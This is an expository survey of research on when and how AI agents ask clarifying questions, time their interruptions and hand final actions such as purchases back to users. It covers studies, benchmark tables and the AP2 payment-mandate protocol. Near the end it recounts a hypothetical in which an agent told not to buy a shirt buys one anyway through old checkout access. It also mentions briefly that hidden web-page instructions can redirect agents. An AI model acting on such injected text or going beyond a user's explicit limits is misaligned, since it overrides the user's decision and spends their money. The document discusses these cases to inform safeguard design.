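The agent needs a list of possible endpoints to calculate either measure. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) gets this list by having the model write many solutions that all fit the user's words. The model then writes a handful of candidate questions and works out what the answer to each would be if each solution were the right one. The program asks the user the question whose answers split the solutions most evenly, then discards the solutions that the reply rules out. Kobalczyk and colleagues expected this to work better than asking the model for a good question directly, because training data contains far more solutions than clarifying questions.

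They treat all the solutions as equally likely, because the model's probabilities reflect what people in general want and may not suit this user. In the delivery example, "front or back?" and "your house or next door?" would then each yield exactly 1 bit. A version that used the model's probabilities did clearly worse in their tests. But the task was to guess an arbitrary animal, so there was no history to learn from. A drone with a record of where the last 20 parcels went should use it.

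In the animal game, the model could ask ten yes-or-no questions. The program chose each question from five candidates by checking them against 20 sampled animals. With this method, the model ranked the right animal higher among its guesses, and did so after fewer questions, than when it chose the questions itself. The advantage was large with GPT-3.5 Turbo and much smaller with GPT-4o-mini, the more capable model.

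Choosing questions for information gain also helped on coding problems, where the programs the models wrote after four questions passed hidden tests more often. Asking what a function should return for a given input was more informative than asking whether a proposed result was correct, though the first question would be harder for a person to answer. The benefit of choosing questions for information gain was again smaller with better models. Both models are long out of date, so current ones may need less help of this kind.

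Information gain can also guide training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that reduce uncertainty, and *CLAIM* (2026) reports that a model asked worse questions when the questions in its training examples were no longer selected by information gain.

### Questions about tool calls

A software agent can get the list of possible endpoints from its tools. A calendar tool accepts only certain dates, and a phone tool can only call numbers in the address book. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to call "Alex from work". An agent that considers only the wording may ask which Alex, but if only one Alex has a work number, the agent can find the right one in the address book without asking.

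In their system, SAGE-Agent, the model drafts several possible tool calls and marks the values it doesn't know. A known value has a certainty of 1, an unknown value with n permitted options has a certainty of 1/n, and an unknown value with unlimited options has a certainty close to zero. The certainty π of a call is the product of these numbers. The value of a question is the expected rise in the certainty of the best call:

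value(q) = E[max π after the answer] − max π now

For "front or back?" this is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The program subtracts 0.5 for each earlier question about the same value, to avoid pestering the user. It stops asking when the best remaining score is less than a tenth of the best call's certainty or it reaches a fixed limit.

With these settings, a drone that began with "front or back?" would then guess, because a second question about the location could add at most 0.4 and would lose 0.5 for being a repeat. The formula also treats every wrong call as equally bad, so it would rank "front or back?" above "your house or next door?".

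Suri and colleagues tested the system on requests about documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files, and a simulated user answered its questions. The table gives results for the ambiguous requests. Accuracy is the percentage of tool calls in which every value was correct.

| Method | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Questions per task, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-14B | Questions per task, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
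| Ordinary agent that can ask | 42.9% | 2.68 | 40.3% | 1.78 |
| Method of Kobalczyk and colleagues | 45.6% | 3.42 | 43.0% | 2.45 |
| Agent told what each tool accepts | 55.7% | 2.56 | 51.1% | 2.07 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 54.6% | 1.41 |

Most of the accuracy gain came without the formula. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.9% to 55.7% when it was told what each tool accepts, and to 54.3% when it was prompted to think about ambiguities first. The formula contributed more by cutting the number of questions nearly in half. Even so, SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o asked an average of 1.08 questions per task when the request was already complete. Newer models have since replaced both models tested.

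### Questions people can answer

These calculations mostly assume that the user knows the answer and gives it correctly. If one in ten answers to "front or back?" were wrong, the question would yield 0.53 bits instead of 1, which is less than "your house or next door?" would yield if everyone answered it correctly.

*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a program for robots that fetch things, which considers how easy its questions are to answer. When someone says "bring me a book" and there are several, a model that can interpret images lists each book's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations. The program asks about the attribute with the highest information gain. If several tie, it chooses the one that people find easiest to recall. To rank the attributes by ease of recall, the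 researchers had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it and put its attributes in order. Text and colour usually came first, and size came last for all six kinds of object.

A test reported in October 2026 used crowd workers, 120 scenes from a university campus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which Google has since replaced. The robot in the test could ask only one question.

| How the robot chose its question | Correct object identified | Average rank for ease (1 is best, 3 is worst) |
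|---|---|---|
| Model wrote any question it liked | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model chose one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, then ease | 88.5% | 1.36 |

For a group of books, the first method mentioned one title and asked which book to bring. The second asked which colour the user wanted, and the third offered a choice of red, orange or white. The third method clearly did best, but the experiment didn't test information gain without the ease ranking, so it doesn't show how much the ranking helped. The researchers also chose scenes where one good question could resolve the ambiguity, and assumed that the robot had detected every object correctly. In a real home, ease of answering should probably count as more than a tie-breaker.

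Sometimes the user doesn't know the endpoint either. In *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Dogan, Patel and colleagues (2024) showed ten people a video of a cluttered home and asked them to tell a robot to fetch eight objects. Of the 80 instructions, 22 gave an ambiguous location, 16 gave a wrong one and 13 gave none, which is 64% in total. The researchers had designed the task to make people forget where things were, and showed them the home only once. People would presumably do better in their own homes, although they lose things there too.

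Asking "where is it?" doesn't help in these cases, so the robot asks about a property the user is more likely to remember, such as whether the cup is full, clean or made of glass. A full coffee cup is probably not in a cupboard, and a dirty one may be in the sink. The robot chooses the property with the highest information gain and uses the answers to predict the room, then the place within it. After two questions it guesses, even if it is still unsure.

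Dogan and colleagues tested this on 713 descriptions of objects, none of which mentioned a location. Answers to the robot's questions came from a prepared list of each object's properties. With a small model trained on object properties, the robot's first guess at the room was right 22% of the time without questions, 58% after random questions and 72% after informative ones. Most of the gain came from asking any questions, and choosing informative ones added another 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B got the room right 50% of the time when it chose its own questions and 73% when the program chose them. GPT-4o did about as well either way.

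A user with a rough idea of the location can also show it on a map. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2025) compared three ways to do this. Users could mark points and set a probability for each with a slider, paint a heat map over the likely areas, or mark points and rank them. The 28 participants, all from the US Naval Research Laboratory, had to tell a robot where an umbrella and a bag might be.

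Ranking took 109 seconds on average, painting 141 and setting probabilities 152. Ranking also got the highest usability score and ordered the locations about as accurately as setting probabilities did. Painting was the least accurate, but this did little harm in a simulated search, possibly because a vague patch of colour led the robot to check nearby places too. The participants had the true probabilities in front of them, so the study tested how well each interface conveys a belief, but real users' beliefs may be wrong. Even ranking takes far too long for one parcel if the customer knows which door they want and could tap it on the map.

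### Detecting the gap, asking and using the answer

For a question to be useful, the agent must notice that it needs to ask, choose the question well and act on the reply. *Ambig-SWE* measures all three steps on the 500 coding issues in SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 Python projects. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary too vague to solve the problem from, and it also played the user. In that role it could see the full issue, the developers' comments on it and the names of the files to change, and it answered "I don't have that information" when asked about anything else.

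To test detection, the researchers gave each agent either the full issue or the summary, along with one of three prompts that differed in how strongly they encouraged questions. The correct response was to ask when given the summary and not to ask when given the full issue, so an agent that never asked would score 50%. The last column comes from a separate test in which the agents had to ask.

| Model | Detection, neutral prompt | Detection, moderate encouragement | Detection, strong encouragement | Questions when required to ask |
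|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 4.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 3.80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 2.61 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.02 |

When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 18% of the incomplete issues and asked needlessly about only 3% of the complete ones. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked about 36% of the complete ones. Llama asked about nearly everything once it had any encouragement, DeepSeek asked less as the encouragement increased, and Qwen never asked at all. Developers can't assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

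The researchers measured how much the agents learned by how far the user's answers changed a numerical representation of the agents' knowledge. Qwen scored 0.179, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 while asking a third fewer questions. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked for technical details that the user didn't have. Llama asked general questions, such as whether there were any workarounds, and scored 0.101. The measure gives all information equal weight, so an answer can score well without helping to fix the bug.

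All six models solved more issues when they could ask about the summary than when they couldn't, but fewer than when they had the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as with the full issue, the two older Claude models up to 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. Claude Haiku 3.5 is weaker at programming than Claude Sonnet 3.5 but benefited about as much from the answers, so the ability to use answers well seems to be partly separate from programming skill. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway. It solved 52.4% of the issues where it was told which files to change and 55.4% of the others.

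GPT-4o removed more detail than real users usually leave out. Vague issues written by people more often include error messages and bits of code, which may make the missing details harder to notice but easier to fill in. The simulated user was also probably more cooperative than a real one.

Newer models have replaced all six. In the *Ask or Assume?* tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone solved 87% as many issues as it did with the full description, much like Claude Sonnet 4 here. It closed most of the remaining gap only with a second agent's help. Newer models still depend on encouragement to ask, as the search agents did. More reasoning doesn't seem to be a substitute, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that other models besides GPT-5.4-mini tended to ask less as their reasoning effort increased.

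### Wording the question and handling silence

A question should cover one issue. If an agent asks where to save a report, what to call it and whether to replace the old one, a reply of "yes, that's fine" may refer to any or all of these. The agent should first ask about the issue that could cause the largest loss, which here is replacing the old report. If the user wants to replace it, the agent also knows which folder and name to use.

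Concrete options make the question easier to answer. If the agent asks "Finance/Reports or your desktop?" instead of "Which folder?", the user only has to recognise the right folder, not remember it. The list should be short and include "somewhere else", since the agent may have missed the endpoint the user wants. The options should also differ in ways the user cares about. For example, someone who doesn't know what a staging server is can still say whether customers should see the change today.

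The agent can also say what it will do if the user doesn't choose. This default saves effort, but people tend to accept defaults without much thought, so it should be the endpoint with the lowest expected loss.

If a user answers "I don't know", rephrasing the question will probably only annoy them. The agent can look for the answer elsewhere, or ask about something the user does know, such as who needs to read the report. If that fails, it should pick an endpoint that is easy to undo and tell the user which one it picked. The agent can also allow for this answer when deciding whether to ask. If one customer in five can't say whether the parcel should go to their own house or next door, the question saves 4.7 minutes on average instead of 5.9, which is still much more than the minute it takes to ask.

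If the user doesn't reply, what the agent should do depends on whether its default action is easy to undo. An agent could write, "Should I save this in Finance/Reports or on your desktop? If I don't hear from you by five, I'll put it in Finance/Reports as a new file." That default is safe because the user can move the file later. But the agent shouldn't overwrite the old report or place a large order just because a deadline has passed. In those cases it should prepare everything and wait for an answer. An agent that can't wait in place, such as a delivery drone outside a house, can take the parcel back to the depot.

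## When to ask during a task

An agent has to choose when to ask as well as what to ask. If a delivery drone waits until it is hovering over the house to ask where to leave a parcel, the customer may not reply in time, although they could easily have answered before take-off. But an early question can waste the user's time if the agent would have found the answer as it worked.

### How work uses up the value of an answer

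An answer is worth less once the agent has acted without it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit. Let V(t) be the value of learning a missing fact after t actions, and C(t) the share of those actions that depended on the fact. Their commitment model is

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose an agent has taken ten actions on a quarterly report, and six of them depended on whether the user meant calendar or fiscal quarters. The user's answer is then at most 40% as valuable as it was at the start, and possibly less, because the agent also has to reconcile the new work with the old.

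Gulati and colleagues expected answers about different facts to lose value at different rates as a task goes on. An answer about the goal, meaning what to produce, should lose value quickly because the goal affects nearly every action from the start. An answer about the location of the input data should lose value more slowly because the location affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent may find it by searching.

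The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that the agent can't undo anything. If the first action depended on the missing fact, C is 1 and the answer has no value under the formula, even though the agent could start again. C can also fall as unrelated actions accumulate, which raises the limit even though the earlier work is still wrong. Gulati and colleagues tested the prediction by supplying the missing fact at different times and counting successes, but they didn't measure C.

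### Supplying the missing fact at different times

The experiment used 84 of the incomplete tasks that Pu and colleagues had made by deleting details from three benchmarks. In some runs the agent had the full instructions, and in others it never learned the missing fact. In the rest, the user supplied it in a message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format," after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the average length of a run with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so it measured the value of the information separately from the agent's ability to notice that it was missing.

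With three attempts per condition, this came to over 6,000 runs. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2. All four now have successors. The table shows pass@3 on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. Each "pair" is one task attempted by one model.

| Benchmark and missing fact | Pairs | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
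|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as having it from the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action. One task asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". The user wanted CSV, but the models produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. An agent that learned at 10% that the user wanted CSV wrote it from the beginning. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions,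 and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

Delaying the answer reduced success more slowly on MCP-Atlas when the missing fact was the location of the input rather than the goal. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent can wait until about halfway through the task to ask for the location. The evidence is thin, because the answer never helped much. Its advantage over no answer fell from 0.13 at 10% of the way through to 0.03 at 30%, about the same proportional loss as for the goal. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, answers about the input had lost about two-thirds of their advantage by 90%, while answers about the goal had lost a little over a third.

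The samples are small. The drop from 0.78 to 0.50 means that 9 pairs out of 18 succeeded instead of 14, and several pairs share a task. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about goals did better at 70% of the run than at 50%, probably by chance. Answers were significantly better than none only up to 30% of the run, and only for goals and constraints (such as a threshold or a date range) in tasks that agents always failed without the missing fact. An answer in a separate message may also stand out more than the same words in a long instruction, which could explain why some agents that got the fact late did better than agents that had it from the start.

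On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, the timing of answers about the goal made no clear difference. Pass@3 was 0.08 to 0.12 with an answer, whenever it came, and 0.12 without one. It was only 0.20 even with full instructions, so there was little room for improvement. Gulati and colleagues argue that the effect of timing depends mainly on the task, because different models' results on the same tasks were correlated. But the correlation was strongest on TheAgentCompany, where timing made no clear difference, so it may mostly reflect that the same tasks were hard for different models.

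Late answers also led to more wasted work. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of earlier actions that didn't appear in runs with full instructions rose from 0.7 when the answer came 10% of the way through to 10.4 when it came 90% of the way through. These figures are upper estimates of the waste, since some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful.

### Whether a late answer is worse than none

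In Gulati and colleagues' tests on SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through a run scored 0.71, while agents that never learned it scored 0.46. The paper's tables don't support the claim in its abstract that delaying any type of clarification past the middle of a run "degrades performance below never asking at all".

The tables contain 22 results for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through a task, covering each benchmark and type of fact. Twelve are higher than the result with no answer, four are equal and six are lower, three of them by one percentage point. The clearest drop is for input information at 90% on MCP-Atlas, where the result is 0.25 with the answer and 0.33 without it, a difference of only about two pairs in 28.

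A late answer can still do harm. In one task, the agent wrote a correct budget report, then learned halfway through the task that all figures should be in thousands. Agents that tried to convert the existing report sometimes introduced rounding errors and scored lower than if they had left it alone. An agent that gets a late answer should consider whether to redo the work, patch it, or leave it and tell the user. But being past the midpoint is not a general reason to avoid asking.

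### When agents ask if they are free to choose

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which three models worked on incomplete TheAgentCompany tasks and could ask a simulated user questions. They warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
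| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

The paper concludes that none of the models asked at the best time. But it bases the best time to ask about goals on the short MCP-Atlas tasks, and on TheAgentCompany the timing of answers about goals hardly mattered. The paper also describes GPT-5.2 as asking too much, although every task was missing something. GPT-5.2's low success rate suggests that its questions didn't help much, but the models also differ in how well they do the work.

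In real use, agents seem to ask more often on harder tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it did so to let the user choose between possible approaches 35% of the time and to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time. The data don't show whether these were the right times to stop.

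### When to settle the endpoint

None of these experiments tested when to ask where to leave the result. Pu and colleagues class "Which team? Email or chat?" as a question about context, the type with the fewest results, from only five pairs on MCP-Atlas and 12 on SWE-Bench Pro. The commitment model's implications for endpoints are therefore inferences rather than measured results.

The model suggests that an agent should settle what to produce before it starts, because that shapes the early work. Where to leave the result may not matter until just before the committing action. In the parcel example, asking "your house or next door?" saved the customer 5.9 minutes on average. If the flight takes 12 minutes and both houses are on the same route, the answer is as useful in the eleventh minute as at take-off, but almost useless once the drone releases the parcel. If the customer might want the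 parcel at an office across town, however, the whole route depends on the answer, so the drone needs it before take-off. Depot staff also have to know which parcel to send before they load it.

Suppose an agent will spend 40 minutes on a report and doesn't know whether it is for the board, which wants a summary, or for the finance team, which wants full tables. If the agent's guess has a 60% chance of being right and all of the work depends on it, asking halfway through instead of at the start wastes an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes of work. The agent can wait until just before it saves the file to ask which folder to use and whether to replace last month's version, without wasting any work.

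The formula doesn't reflect how abruptly the value of an answer falls at the end of a task. If saving the file is one of 50 actions, it raises C to only 2%, even if it overwrites the only copy of an old report. By the formula, the answer would still have 98% of its value, even though the user has already lost the file. For the formula to work for endpoints, C would have to weight each action by how hard it is to undo.

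Some details that seem to matter only at the last step also affect earlier ones. The agents that wrote JSON, for example, had built their work around that format. The choice of folder can also matter early. If clients can open the folder, the report should leave out salaries. The agent can check whether the answer would change anything it is about to do. If it wouldn't, the question can wait.

Waiting also gives the agent a chance to find the answer itself. While collecting figures for the report, it may discover that all 12 earlier reports are in one folder. The HiL-Bench benchmark found that many gaps appear only during the work, so an agent can't ask everything at the start.

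### If the user may have left

The main reason to ask about the folder early is that the user may be gone by the time the agent needs to know. Suppose a question takes the user one minute, and there is a 30% chance that the agent will find the answer on its own. If the user is away when the agent asks, the report arrives ten minutes late. Let u be the probability of that. The expected losses are

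asking at the start: 1

asking at the end: 0.7 × (1 + 10u)

With these figures, asking at the start is better if u is above about 4%. If nobody needs the report until tomorrow, a ten-minute delay does no harm, so the agent can wait. A drone has a stronger reason to ask early, because it may have to fly the parcel back if nobody replies.

Users do leave while an agent is running. Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026). Nearly all of them used agents several times a day. Eleven switched to other work while an agent ran, and seven used their phones or social media. Ten also said they often watched the agent, so people who switched away weren't always out of reach. One person missed the end of a run despite watching for it, and said this happened "all the time".

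When an agent should ask also depends on how long it will work. According to Anthropic, half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the user would usually still be there to answer a question at the end. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns took over 45 minutes. An agent that expects to work that long should ask about the folder before it starts.

An agent can keep working after it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models a question that stays open until the user answers, while the agent continues with other parts of the task or searches for the answer. If the search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question. Asking sooner can therefore be right when the agent has other work to do, because the user can reply during that work. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search its records before asking. An otherwise identical agent with one piece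 of work left should ask at once, which raises the chance that the user has to answer from 50% to 75%.

The model also allows a rough comparison of early and late questions. In 864 simulated cases, three or four agents shared one person. Agents following the early rule asked without searching, while those following the late rule worked until blocked, searched once and then asked. Total costs, including delays, averaged 30.9% above the best possible for the early rule and 43.1% for the late one. When the person was always available, the figures were 6.3% and 55.5%. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, the early rule's figure rose to 60.1%, because the agents kept asking for things they might have found themselves. The two rules also differ in whether the agent searches, so the results don't isolate the effect of timing.

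For the report, the agent could ask about the folder at the start and collect figures while it waits for an answer. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across devices, lets an agent retrieve past records while it waits for confirmation, but holds back any action that needs the user's consent. *Calm Agent* (2026) argues that users may give a long task only a few seconds of attention at a time, and that the agent should keep the task ready and show what input it needs. A user who returns after an hour should see "Finance/Reports or your desktop?" without having to read the whole run.

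### What an interruption does to the user

A question that isn't urgent can stay on the screen until the user is ready to answer, but an urgent one may have to interrupt them. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They had 25 people divide recordings of computer tasks into steps, and used the results to predict good and bad moments to interrupt. Sixteen students then edited a document, summarised a video and searched the web. A full-screen window interrupted them with a news paragraph, for which they had to choose a headline.

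Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher at the predicted worst moments than at the predicted best ones. The timing had no significant effect on how long the main tasks took, so a poorly timed question can annoy and frustrate the user even if it doesn't slow them down. In two of the three tasks, the best moment was after the student finished the content and before they saved it.

An agent would also need to know the folder at that point, but its user is in a different position from the students. They were interrupted in their own work, whereas a user who has given the report to an agent may be in the middle of something else when the agent is ready to save. So the agent has to look for a break in the user's work, and often it can't see one.

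In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer emails as a human-resources manager, with a supervisor interrupting about every two minutes in some rounds. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, people finished in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when not. They made no more errors when interrupted, though they wrote somewhat shorter emails and rated their stress at over 9 out of 20, compared with 6.9 without interruptions. It made little difference whether the interruptions concerned the same topic as the emails. Gulati and colleagues cite this experiment for the harm done by poorly timed interruptions, but Mark and colleagues varied the topic, not the timing. The experiment is relevant here because c, the cost of a question, includes stress as well as time.

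More recent studies of programmers also support interrupting at breaks in the work. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 occasions on which an AI assistant stepped in uninvited. Stepping in between tasks worked best overall, but when the assistant responded to every completed block of code, users ignored about half of its signals. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 developers for five working days. They took up 52% of the suggestions that appeared after they had committed code (saved a finished change to the project's history). They took up 31% of the suggestions that appeared after they had rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62%.

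The same assistant also offered help right after a developer gave it an ambiguous instruction, and developers took up 46% of those offers. There were only 35 offers, and they were suggestions about code, not clarifying questions. Still, the result suggests that an agent can reasonably ask right after an instruction, while the user is still thinking about the task.

### One early batch or single late questions

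An agent that is missing several details can ask about all of them at the start or ask about each one when it matters. No experiment seems to have compared the two approaches, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* leaves to future work the case where a user answers several questions in one sitting.

Whether an agent should ask its questions together or wait until each one comes up depends on how many it would still need to ask later. Suppose each interruption takes one minute of the user's time and each answer takes another half minute. Asking three questions together then takes 2.5 minutes, while asking them separately takes 4.5. But if the agent would find two of the answers itself, waiting is better, because the one remaining question takes only 1.5 minutes. If the agent asks while the user is still giving the instruction, it doesn't interrupt other work, so all three questions take 1.5 minutes.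 Asking them together then takes no longer than waiting, as long as at least one question would have remained.

A batch of questions has to stay short, with separate options for each question. An agent writing a report, for example, could ask who will read it, which folder to use and whether to replace the old version. It should ask about the reader first, because it can start work once it has that answer and leave the other two questions open in the meantime.

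Asking a single question late in the task is better when the answer depends on something the agent hasn't seen yet. For example, it isn't useful to ask whether a substitute coffee is acceptable until the agent knows the usual one is out of stock. If the user will approve the order at checkout anyway, the agent can ask then and avoid a second interruption. Other late questions can wait until the user next checks in, unless the agent has no other work left or is about to do something it can't undo.

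## Leaving the final step to the user

An agent that has prepared an order can leave the purchase to the user, who may then catch a mistake that the agent's questions didn't reveal. There are three ways to hand back the final step, which differ in how much of the endpoint the user sees before that step is taken. The agent can stop and let the user act, for example by leaving an email unsent or a cart unpaid. It can ask the user to approve one exact action and then carry it out. Or the user can approve limits in advance, and the agent acts within them.

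| Form | Parcel | Report | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| User takes the last step | Customer collects the parcel from a pickup point | User moves the finished draft over the old file | User pays for the cart |
| User approves one exact action | Customer sees a photo of the spot and taps "drop here" | User approves replacing one named file | User approves the final order |
| User approves limits in advance | "Anywhere on the back patio" | "You can replace anything in the drafts folder" | "One bag of either of these, up to $25" |

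Users have the most control when they take the last step themselves, because they can still change the draft or the cart. This is also easy to enforce, since an agent without the user's payment details can't pay. Only telling the agent to stop is a much weaker safeguard. In a hypothetical case from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. It can do this because the shop access the user gave it weeks earlier still covers checkout, and the shop's system never receives the instruction not to buy.

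Approving an exact action takes less effort than setting limits in advance, but the user has to be there when the agent is ready. Advance limits suit someone who will be away, such as a person who wants concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. The agent then makes the final choice without showing it to the user first, so it is still guessing, but within a smaller range.

### Approving the exact order

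Online payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy". Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let shops and payment companies check what a user has authorised an agent to buy. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers both approval of an exact purchase and limits that the user sets in advance.

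AP2 records the user's permission in *mandates*, which are digitally signed so that any later change can be detected. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the payment method. A mandate is *closed* if it fixes a specific purchase and *open* if it sets limits for a later one.

The purchase involves a shopping agent, a merchant, the merchant's payment processor and a *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's payment details. The user gives approval on a *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model may control. Hidden instructions on a web page can change what a language model does, so AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to carry out all the checks.

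If the user is present, a coffee order goes through these steps, which AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out in more detail:

1. The user asks for coffee, and the agent fills a cart with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the finished checkout, which fixes the items and the price.
3. The agent picks one of the payment methods held by the credential provider.
4. The trusted surface shows the user the order and the payment, and asks for consent and proof of identity, such as a fingerprint.
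5. The trusted surface signs both mandates. Each is tied to the checkout by a *hash*, a code calculated from the checkout's contents.
6. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token that can pay for this purchase.
7. The merchant checks that the approved order matches the current cart and starts the payment. The payment processor checks the Payment Mandate again.
8. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

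If anyone swaps the coffee or changes the price after step 5, the hash no longer matches and the merchant has to reject the order, so the agent can't show the user one order and place another. The fingerprint proves who approved the order, but not that they read it.

### Signing limits and leaving

A user who wants the coffee when its price drops below $20 may be asleep when that happens. In this case, the user signs open mandates beforehand:

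1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy and writes the limits.
2. The trusted surface shows the limits to the user, who proves their identity and signs them.
3. The user leaves. Later, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the checkout.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout, signs them with its own cryptographic key and presents them along with the user's open ones.
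5. The credential provider checks the order against the payment limits, and the merchant checks it against the limits on shops and items. If a check fails, the purchase stops.

The open mandates include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last an hour. The agent must not try a second purchase under the same limits until it has a receipt rejecting the first, because otherwise it might order the coffee twice.

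The merchant or credential provider can also return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the user back to approve the exact order. A merchant might do this if the user's request doesn't identify a specific product.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two kinds of limit on an order: a list of permitted merchants, and a quantity and list of acceptable products for each line of the order. In its example, the user will accept either red or blue shoes, plus one particular kind of socks. An order with both colours of shoes fails, and so does an order without the socks. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds limits on the payment, including a maximum amount, a range of dates and a total budget for repeated purchases.

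Older descriptions of AP2 use other names for these records. In AP2's *Core Concepts*, a present user signs a Cart Mandate and an absent user signs an Intent Mandate. Version 0.2 replaces these with closed and open Checkout Mandates. The Intent Mandate included product categories and the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language, while code can check the limits in version 0.2.

### An order that meets every limit

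Suppose a user says "order more coffee" before going on holiday. They grind their own coffee and only want whole beans, but they don't mention this. The agent writes some limits, the user signs them, and two days later the agent places an order.

| Limit the user signed | What the agent ordered | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A or Shop B | Shop A | Yes |
| House blend, 1 kg, whole bean or ground | House blend, 1 kg, ground | Yes |
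| Two bags | Two bags | Yes |
| No more than $50 | $44 | Yes |
| Before Friday | Thursday | Yes |

The merchant's code accepts the order, and the user receives two kilograms of coffee they don't want. The agent mistakenly put ground coffee on the list, and the user didn't notice when they signed it. Every later check compares the order with the list, so none of them can find the error.

Limits are safe only if the user would be happy with every order they allow. Taking ground coffee off the list would solve the problem here, but tighter limits more often leave the agent unable to order anything, for example when the shop runs out of whole beans. If the limits specify one product, one shop and a fixed quantity, only the price and the time remain open, so setting them is close to approving the exact order.

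AP2's documentation describes the limits as a bound on the worst case if a language model makes a poor choice, and doesn't promise that the agent will choose well. In terms of the earlier cost comparison, the limits cap the loss from a wrong guess but don't make the guess more likely to be right.

The user's best chance to catch the mistake is when the agent repeats the request back. "I'll order two bags of coffee for under $50" would hide it, but "I'll order two bags, whole bean or ground" would probably reveal it. The agent also has to translate preferences such as "the usual roast" into product codes, because the merchant's software can't interpret the phrase. Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2, but each one needs an exact rule that software can apply.

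### Choosing which actions need approval

An agent can't ask for approval of every click, so someone has to decide which actions need it. OpenAI leaves much of that decision to the model. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warns that an agent may misunderstand a task, for example by deleting all the files when asked to clean up the desktop. The model should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

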